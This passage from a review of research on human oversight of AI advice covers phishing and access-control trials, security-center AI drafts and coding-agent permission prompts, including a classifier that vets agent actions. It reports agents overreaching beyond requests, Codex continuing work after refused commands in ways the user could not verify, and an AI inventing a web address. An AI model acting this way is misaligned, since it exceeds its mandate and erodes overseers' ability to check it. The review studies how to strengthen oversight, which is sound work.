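In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) replied that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reanalyzed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that a typical study had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten studies included feedback, and these supplied 98 of the 370 results. The table gives their estimates of how people and AI together compared with the better of the two alone.

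| Studies | With feedback (g) | Without feedback (g) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results. Explanations with feedback were associated with better ones, but that estimate is based on 24 results and its interval includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues think feedback lets people check what they infer from an explanation about the AI's reliability. For example, operators who see both might learn that recommendations based on job titles are often wrong while those based on employment records are usually right. That would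 improve their discrimination, which feedback alone did not do for the students.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that offered it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that establishing a cause would require experiments that vary feedback. Their reply weakens the conclusion that people generally make a good AI's decisions worse, but it does not show that feedback would reverse the loss.

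### Learning the task from the advice

People can also learn from advice to make better judgments themselves. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025), students estimated distances between European capitals or the weights of household objects. After each estimate, they saw an advisor's figure and could revise their own, but they never learned the correct answer. The researchers examined whether the advice improved students' first estimates on later questions.

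In the first experiment, with 189 students, first estimates were off by an average of 47% of the true distance among students who had been receiving advice and 70% among those who had not. Revising those estimates after seeing the advice reduced the error by only another 5 points. Across the three experiments, at least three-quarters of the benefit of good advice came from learning from earlier advice. The weight of advice misses that benefit because it measures only how far people revise their estimate on the current question.

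The third experiment gave 160 students advice from either the best or the worst of 76 earlier participants. Good advice improved the first estimates they made afterward, whether or not they knew the advisor's rank. Bad advice had no reliable effect. Unlike the students talking to an always-wrong assistant, these students could learn without feedback, perhaps because a wildly wrong distance looks implausible in a way that a wrong yes-or-no answer doesn't.

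An administrator could similarly learn from an AI's suggestions how many hours of access a repair usually needs. If the AI regularly suggested slightly too many, the administrator might learn to overestimate too. The worst advisor's estimates were off by an average of 146%, so the lack of harm from that advice does not show that people would resist a smaller, more plausible bias.

### Lopsided feedback in access work

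Operators get some feedback from the people whose access they control, but it is mostly about wrong refusals, which bring complaints. They seldom hear about wrong grants, which may show no harm for months. Jones and colleagues gave people either complete feedback or none, so any conclusion drawn here about partial feedback is inference.

Suppose an AI system recommends granting 100 requests and refusing another 100, and is wrong about 10 in each group. The operator accepts every recommendation. Nine of the people wrongly refused complain within a week, but only one of the wrong grants is discovered that year.

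| Recommendation | Number | Wrong | Errors the operator hears about | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| Refuse | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9% |

The AI is equally accurate when it recommends granting access and when it recommends refusing it, but the operator would have good reason to think its recommendations to grant access were much safer. They might then approve those with less checking and start to question the refusals. Overruling the AI would also push the operator toward allowing more access, because an operator who wrongly rejects a recommendation to grant access will hear from the person who needed it, while one who wrongly rejects a recommendation to refuse access will probably hear nothing.

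Complaints are also unreliable evidence of a mistake, because people who were rightly refused may complain too. An operator who treats every complaint as an error would count correct refusals against the AI. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. If a wrong grant leads to a breach, an operator who hears about it eight months later may not remember the AI's recommendation.

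A company could correct some of this imbalance by planting test cases with known answers or by auditing past approvals. The audit would have to sample approvals at random, because an audit based on complaints would miss the wrong grants that operators never hear about.

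## AI advice in access policy and security alert work

Microsoft has tested two of its AI agents with professionals who manage access or investigate alerts. The first trial compared administrators with and without an agent's suggestions. In the second, Microsoft also planted wrong advice to see whether security analysts would notice it.

### A trial with identity administrators

Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, studied an AI agent that suggests changes to a company's sign-in policies. They recruited 162 identity administrators through the freelance marketplace Upwork, 129 of whom had more than three years of experience. A random 79 could see the agent's suggestions, and the other 83 could not. All worked in a simulated small organization and could search the web or use other AI tools.

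| Task | Scoring | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find two overlapping policies to merge | 0.5 for each correct policy | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Say which standard policies are missing | F1 score, from 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan the gradual introduction of a new policy | A language model graded the plan from 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to the policies that should cover them | 1 for the right policy and at least half the right users, otherwise 0 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
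| Total | 0 to 4 | 1.80 | 2.66 |

Administrators who finished in good faith earned $35. Those in the top 30% for speed and accuracy combined earned between $55 and $85. Because speed counted, accepting a suggestion without checking it could increase an administrator's earnings. Busy administrators can also benefit from skipping checks at work, but nobody in the trial risked causing a breach.

The total score was 48% higher with the agent. Administrators with the agent took 40 minutes on average, 35% less than the 62 minutes taken by those without it. Bono and colleagues also report a time saving of 43% at equal accuracy. They used the times and scores of the administrators without the agent to predict how long that group would have needed to match the other group's scores. The 43% therefore depends on the assumption that more time would have raised that group's scores.

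The F1 score for the missing policies combines two rates. Precision is the share of the policies an administrator called missing that really were missing, and recall is the share of the missing policies that the administrator found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose five policies are missing and an administrator names four, two of them correctly. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44. Administrators using the agent did about that well on average. The agent tripled the score, but relying on those answers would still have left large gaps in a company's protection.

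The trial measured the agent's average benefit, but the results do not show how often its suggestions were wrong or whether administrators noticed. An average of 0.46 could mean that the agent found every missing policy and many administrators ignored its suggestions (under-acceptance), or that the agent's list was poor and nearly everyone copied it (over-acceptance). A company would need opposite remedies for these problems. Bono and colleagues say they did not measure overreliance.

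Microsoft also sells the agent, and its staff tested it on the four tasks they designed it for. In a product announcement, Microsoft says the agent finds an average of 26 policy gaps per customer each month and that 73% of customers using it have made meaningful security improvements. The announcement does not include the number of mistaken suggestions.

### Planted errors in phishing alerts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured over-acceptance directly. In it, 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of these analysts, 56 saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons for each email, and 52 worked without AI. The other 59 saw the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts but did not know that an AI was involved.

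The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono reversed two of its verdicts for each analyst and supplied plausible reasons. He changed the verdict on one harmless email to "malicious" and on one malicious email to "not malicious". Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts without AI who reached the same answer | Analysts who saw the verdict and agreed |
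|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", correct | 65% | 86% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 17% | 46% |
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict from the AI missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. When the "not malicious" verdict was correct, analysts who saw it raised fewer false alarms than those without AI. The differences for "malicious" verdicts could easily be due to chance.

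In signal detection terms, d′ for the first two rows is 1.34 without the verdicts and 1.18 with them, while c falls from 0.28 to −0.49. The verdicts made analysts more willing to call an email harmless, but there is no sign that they helped analysts tell harmless emails from malicious ones. Each analyst saw only one wrong verdict of each kind, so the small drop in d′ means little. The planted errors were on emails that the agent had originally judged correctly, whereas its real mistakes may be on harder emails, which people would also be more likely to get wrong.

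The data fit Bono's conclusion that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. Bono also argues that showing analysts "not malicious" verdicts is of little use because they mostly agree with them. Microsoft's product closes those emails automatically. But analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict caught the malicious email 54% of the time, and automatic closing would catch none. The next table applies the trial's rates to 100 "not malicious" verdicts, of which 95 are correct.

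| Arrangement | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts judge the emails without AI | 0.9 | 33 |
| Analysts see the agent's verdicts | 2.3 | 13 |
| The agent closes all 100 | 5 | 0 |

On these figures, automatic closing is best if missing a malicious email is less than about five times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Showing analysts the verdicts is best if it is between about five and 14 times as bad, and having them judge the emails without the verdicts is best if it is worse than that. The calculation leaves out the analysts' time, and counting it would favor automatic closing. It is also rough because the trial had so few planted errors.

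In the trial, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from removing emails the agent had judged harmless, and only 17% came from its advice to analysts, which consisted of its verdicts and reasons.

### An AI companion in a security operations center

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) followed analysts doing their normal work. Two of the researchers worked for 14 months in a university's security operations center, the team that investigates alerts from its networks. They built an AI companion that looks up evidence about an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could read the center's records but not change anything.

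Six other analysts later used the companion on 108 real alerts, though three of the analysts handled 100 of the alerts. The six reused some or all of its text in 98 final reports (91%), kept its verdict in 72 cases (67%), and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%). The counts that Banstola and colleagues report imply the following breakdown.

| Companion's verdict | Alerts | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommended action removed |
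|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

On 34 alerts, analysts deleted the draft's recommended action, such as blocking traffic or isolating a computer, and recommended doing nothing. They still kept most of the text. The median similarity between the draft and the final report was 94% in these cases and 97% in the others. Measuring only text reuse would not have shown that analysts had rejected the advice.

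Analysts closed 26 of the 40 "uncertain" alerts as benign. Fifteen of these concerned traffic suggesting that someone was using a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, information the companion lacked. Closing these alerts was probably a good use of local knowledge, but according to a sample alert of this kind, attackers use the tunnels too. An analyst who always assumed a student was responsible would miss an attack. In 26 cases, analysts also deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty before closing the alert as benign, so a later reader of the report would not know there had been any doubt.

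In the seven cases where the companion said "malicious" and the analyst said "benign", Banstola and colleagues judged that the companion was clearly mistaken in one and that the other six were ambiguous. Another time, the companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this by asking where it came from. Banstola and colleagues take this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant.

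In all of these examples, the companion was too suspicious. Analysts accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts, and any attack it missed would be among those. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but no one independently rechecked the alerts in the field study. In the phishing trial, analysts often accepted "benign" verdicts that were wrong.

Banstola and colleagues argue that analysts adopted the companion because they could check its evidence easily. At first, the companion reported its findings from other security tools as text. Analysts were reluctant to accept these findings even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating every search. The researchers then made the companion attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Separate software captured the screenshots, so the language model could not invent them as it could invent a search result in text.

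Analysts used the companion on only three alerts in the four weeks before this change and on 105 afterward. By the last four weeks, it handled 48% of the center's alerts. The median similarity between drafts and final reports rose from 50% to 97%, although three alerts are far too few for a reliable comparison. Analysts were also getting used to the companion, and the researchers made other improvements.

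The screenshots may also have helped because analysts already had to collect them for their own reports, so the companion was doing a tedious part of their job. Analysts kept at least some of the companion's screenshots in 90% of the later reports, but this does not show that they examined them. As with citations, evidence that is easy to check may increase trust even among people who don't check it.

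Analysts could also write their own instructions for the companion. The median similarity was 98% with their instructions and 70% with the original ones. Their instructions made the drafts more useful, but may also have made the companion more likely to repeat an analyst's assumptions. For example, one analyst told it that everything on the university's domain was "not malicious", which would be wrong if an attacker had taken over a university computer.

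High adoption does not show that analysts could tell good advice from bad, because nobody established whether most of the companion's verdicts were correct. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the companion influenced the analysts, who therefore "were not independent evaluators for accuracy".

### Periodic access reviews

No published trial appears to have tested AI recommendations in periodic access reviews. Microsoft's documentation for its withdrawn Access Review Agent explains how the agent worked but reports no test of whether it improved decisions. In recurring reviews, the agent based its recommendations partly on reviewers' earlier decisions. If reviewers had approved everyone without looking, the agent could have recommended approval again because of those approvals.

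Researchers have studied how to help people with access reviews since at least 2014, when Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov published *To Authorize or Not Authorize*. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing recommendations. It cites a real case in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of permissions. Ten experts interviewed for the paper estimated that about 23% of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive.

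Baumer and colleagues asked 102 students to review 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive, and a document described what each team needed. For every permission, the software preselected "accept" for one group, "reject" for a second, and nothing for the third.

| Option already selected | Permissions accepted | Share of accepted permissions that were excessive | Average time |
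|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 21.0% | 26 minutes |
| Accept | 58.7% | 20.8% | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 51.8% | 22.9% | 21 minutes |

Preselecting an option saved time but hardly affected accuracy. Students who saw "reject" preselected revoked more permissions, but the extra ones included some that people needed. Two students seem to have left every option unchanged, as several of the experts had feared.

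These results are reassuring, but they may not apply to AI advice. An AI recommendation seems to be based on knowledge of the case, unlike a default that is the same for every permission. The students could also work out the right answers from the document, while real reviewers often have no such guide. Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software used in the experiment.

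### The lack of a direct experiment

A direct test would be a judge-advisor experiment that varied both the correctness and the confidence of AI advice on granting, reviewing or revoking other people's access. No such experiment appears to have been published. The phishing trial varied correctness, but analysts did not answer before seeing the advice, and Bono did not vary how sure the agent sounded.

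Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related question with 307 smartphone users in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* Participants decided whether apps should have access to data such as their location or contacts. They then saw some of the decisions a language model had made for them, with its reasons, and said whether they agreed.

In 611 cases, the participant and the model reached opposite decisions about whether to allow access. After reading the model's reasons, participants agreed with it 49% of the time, disagreed 42% of the time and were unsure the rest of the time. They agreed 60% of the time if they had first chosen to allow access without a time limit, but only 27% of the time if they had first refused it. Participants were therefore more likely to accept advice that was stricter than their own decision. That may be partly because the choices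 were hypothetical, so nobody lost a feature they wanted by agreeing to a refusal.

Participants rated the model's decision rather than making a new one, so the 49% is not quite a switch rate. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correct reasons from merely persuasive ones. People deciding about their own phones may also behave differently from operators responsible for a company's data.

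*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) tested ways of showing confidence to analysts, using simulated analysts who either investigated or closed network alerts. It treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an analyst should investigate any alert with at least a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being an attack. Simulated analysts who saw poorly calibrated confidence scores investigated only alerts scored at 70% or above, while those with a better display followed the 9% rule and missed fewer attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir chose both rules in advance, so the result does not show how real analysts would respond to either display. They propose a study with human analysts to test this.

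## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

A programmer who works with an AI agent may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, nearly all for harmless commands. The programmer has to notice the rare dangerous one, whereas most access reviewers have to find many excessive permissions in a long list.

### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent works in a loop. Its language model proposes an action, and the surrounding program checks whether that action needs approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code's manual mode lets it read files and search text without asking, but it needs approval to run commands or change files. The user can allow the action once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse it.

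Refusing a request doesn't usually end the task, because the agent looks for another way to finish it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a programmer who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits that had prompted the refusals.

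The text of a command may not show what the command will do. A prompt to run a setup script is short and looks routine, but approving it lets everything in the script run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. Like the incidents at Meta and Amazon, these reports do not show how often users decide well.

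Many people reduce the number of prompts by approving whole classes of commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of the rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

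### Why repetition wears down attention

People respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it, which psychologists call habituation. This saves effort when the signal contains no new information, but it also happens with warnings. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures. Part of that drop is harmless, because people need less time to reread a message they remember.

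In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) looked for habituation by scanning the brains of 22 people as they viewed security warnings and ordinary software screenshots. Participants saw 20 warnings and 20 screenshots six times each, mixed with 20 screenshots that appeared only once. Over the six showings, activity fell steadily in areas that process images and rose in areas associated with mind wandering. Some regions responded more strongly to warnings than to ordinary screenshots, but their response to warnings faded about as quickly as their response to the screenshots.

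The participants only had to say whether each image was common in their experience. They made no security decisions, so the scans do not show that they would have made worse ones.

A permission prompt also differs from a repeated warning because the command in it changes, so a user who skips the fiftieth prompt may miss a command they have never seen. The familiar layout could make that command easier to overlook. *When information security depends on font size* cites research in which habituation carried over to new warnings that resembled familiar notifications. A prompt to delete a database usually has the same box and buttons as a prompt to run a test.

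### Why people miss rare dangers

People searching for something also miss it more often when it is rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that resembled airport baggage screening, observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a larger gap among players of a game who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

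Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one (a shift in response bias of size g = 1.80). Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably (g = 0.13). The true shift in bias may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

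Feedback after every decision made this shift larger. In the experiments with always-wrong assistants, feedback helped people learn which assistants to distrust. But when targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, and Caruso and colleagues think this strengthens people's expectation that the next image will be empty too. A programmer gets similar but weaker feedback each time an approved command runs without trouble.

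Expecting commands to be safe is reasonable if most of them are. In an invented example, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and running it does 500 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. A user should then refuse any command with more than a 1 in 501 (0.2%) chance of being dangerous. The average command has a 0.1% chance, so the user should approve it, but should refuse if a clue slightly more than doubles the odds of danger. The user can therefore approve most commands but still has to read each one closely enough to notice such a clue.

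Making an agent safer can make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants in a simulated office job 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because automation that removes most threats leaves people more likely to miss the rest.

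Some of these misses happen because people see the target but answer too fast. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for a tool among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key. When 2% of the images contained a tool, the people who could correct their answers at first missed 27% of the tools, but corrections reduced that to 10%. A programmer who approves a deletion out of habit may likewise realize the mistake a second later, but the command may already have run.

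*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which forcing people to slow down did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets. In the paper's own experiments, people found more of the rare targets when the researchers scattered extra images with known targets through the task. The benefit depended on how often the extra images contained the same kind of target, so practice at spotting dangerous deletions might do little to help someone notice that an action would leak private data.

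In all of these studies, people looked for something in a picture or an email. Understanding a command also takes technical knowledge, so someone who doesn't know what a command does will miss the danger however carefully they look.

### Anthropic's data on Claude Code

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless.

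Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan comes up once, in ordinary language, when the user is already thinking about the goal. But plans may also give users more to object to. Someone can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas a command to run the tests leaves little to disagree about.

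Anthropic's controlled trial is better evidence because it included commands that people should have refused. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

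The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, a language model that checks the agent's actions, decides what may run. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. These counts are enough to fill in the rest of the table:

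| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it caught (15%), so they did worse on the commands where a second check could have helped. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier caught would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

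Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with habituation or a growing belief that every command is safe. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by working faster. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may have seen no reason to worry about a test environment.

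Calculating d′ also requires the rate at which testers refused harmless commands, which Anthropic did not report. As a rough illustration, suppose that they did so as often as ordinary users reject prompts (3%), and that all of those rejected prompts were harmless. The testers would then have approved 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, giving a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −1.5, which indicate weak discrimination and a very strong lean toward approval. This estimate combines rates from different groups of people doing different work, and it is sensitive to the assumed 3%. If the testers refused 1% of harmless commands, d′ would be about 1.2, and if they refused 6%, it would be about 0.5.

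The decline over a session also has two possible explanations, because the rate at which testers refused harmless commands is missing. If that rate stayed at 3%, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, so they became much worse at recognizing danger. If it fell from 3% to 0.5%, their d′ stayed at about 0.9 and they only became more willing to approve commands. Caruso and colleagues' results on visual search make the second explanation more likely, though both changes could have happened.

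The classifier needs the same check, because software that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the trial. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' work. That version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If the newer version's rates are similar, its advantage over the testers is much too large to be explained by a general tendency to block commands.

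Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it tested its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which could have made them less careful than people at work, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The dangerous command was unrelated to the agent's task, so it may have been easier to notice than a real mistake, which usually looks like a sensible next step. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

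### What programmers say they do

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than they appear in Anthropic's figures. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers and then surveyed 115 software practitioners. The 107 who answered questions about permission requests could choose more than one answer.

| Statement about permission requests | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
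| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

(The statements are paraphrased.) Salerno and colleagues think they probably underestimated the share of people who have become less careful, because participants were reporting on themselves. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

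When there are too many prompts to read, it is sensible to save attention for deletions and unexpected requests, but dangerous commands are not always easy to recognize at a glance. A quarter of respondents (25.2%) said they focus on the command or the title of a request, and neither will reveal a deletion inside a script. People also have to notice that a request is unusual, which becomes harder after a long run of similar ones. One programmer told the interviewers that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

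Several interviewees blamed time pressure as well as boredom. One said that constant clicking defeated the purpose of working faster, and another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish work. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals. A user who repeatedly clicks "allow" may trust the command or may just be tired or in a hurry, and software that treated those clicks as a preference would permanently allow the command in either case.

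### Rules written in advance

If people answer prompts badly because there are so many, they might do better by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had requested. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the request, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions.

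One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the others to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The assistant followed those rules and ran any action outside the four categories automatically.

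| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjustments, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

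People seldom used the rules to decide in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically. Even for private information, where every action in the simulated day was overreach, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". Choosing "ask" was understandable, because they couldn't know what requests would come.

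It is less clear why they then approved so much. They allowed 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Some of this gap could arise because people who wrote "never" blocked actions without seeing a prompt, which left the more permissive people to answer the prompts. But that can't explain why the group as a whole blocked less, and Yan acknowledges that the experiment does not show why. The groups were also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules, but the result was similar among the first participants, whom the software had assigned at random.

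Model review did no better than people in this experiment, whereas Anthropic's classifier did far better than its testers. The gap between 59.6% and 53.9% is small enough to be due to chance, and the model also had a different role in each experiment. In Anthropic's trial, a command counted as blocked as soon as the classifier flagged it. Yan's model flagged all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 necessary ones, but people made the final decision and approved 46% of the overreach. Automatically blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also more than a quarter of the necessary actions.

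People also did much better in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's trial. When approving each action, they blocked about 60% of overreach, compared with 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. They let through 94% of the necessary actions. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 1.8. Several differences could explain the better performance. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages" rather than technical commands. They knew that their job was to supervise the assistant, and they made at most 18 decisions in a session of about 11 minutes. Overreach was also common, at 39% of the actions. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so it is unknown which matters most.

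Yan's measure also has no exact equivalent in Anthropic's trial, because people sometimes welcome overreach. Among people who reviewed each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although no one had requested the call. Many of them may have found it helpful. Other approvals are harder to explain as preferences. Before the task, participants in the rules group had said whether an assistant should ever do certain things unasked. The assistant later requested permission for 56 actions of kinds to which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. The rules group still reported feeling about as much in control as the other two groups.

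## Interface changes that help people tell good advice from bad

A permission prompt usually shows little more than a command, so people might make better decisions if it gave them other information or made them think first. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides designs meant to reduce overreliance into two groups. Some encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves, for example by asking for their own answer. Others tell people more about the AI, such as its reasons or how certain it is. Either kind can change how much advice people accept without helping them tell right advice from wrong, so the results for each need to be considered separately.

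### A first judgment before the advice

In one design, the operator sees the request and records a decision before the AI's recommendation appears. People who see the AI's answer first may only look for reasons to keep it. Deciding first gives them a judgment of their own to compare it with.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rate three defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system rated the first two defendants correctly and the third incorrectly. One group saw the AI's rating first and could confirm or change it, while the other gave its own rating first. For the third defendant, 66% of those who judged first were right before they saw the AI's rating, but only 43% were right afterward. Of those who saw the AI's rating from the start, 34% were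 right. The difference between 43% and 34% could easily be due to chance.

Few people adopted the wrong rating outright. The counts imply that 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended with the AI's rating and 32 with "medium", so the bad advice mostly left people unsure. An unsure access reviewer might choose "Don't know", which in Entra leaves the user's access in place.

In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of people who had seen its rating judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it. Good advice helped, but this comparison does not show whether people who judged first made good use of the advice later.

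*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the design on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing it. The table covers the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute.

| | AI output shown at once | Own judgment first |
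|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 96% | 94% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 38% | 34% |

These rates give a d′ of about 2.1 for radiologists who saw the output at once and 2.0 for those who judged first. Judging first made radiologists slightly more resistant to all advice but apparently no better at recognizing errors, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest improvement. Those who judged first changed only 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI, and they rated the AI less useful than the other group did. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step added little time.

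Having their own opinion doesn't seem to make people more selective about which advice they follow either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, the average weight of advice was 0.51, and people moved toward the AI's answer whether it improved or worsened their own assessment. They seemed to move further toward it under time pressure.

Asking operators for their own judgment before they see the AI's advice may be most useful where accepting wrong advice would be especially harmful. It also creates a record of who changed their mind, so a later audit can show how often operators abandoned a correct answer after seeing the advice.

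### Delays and advice on request

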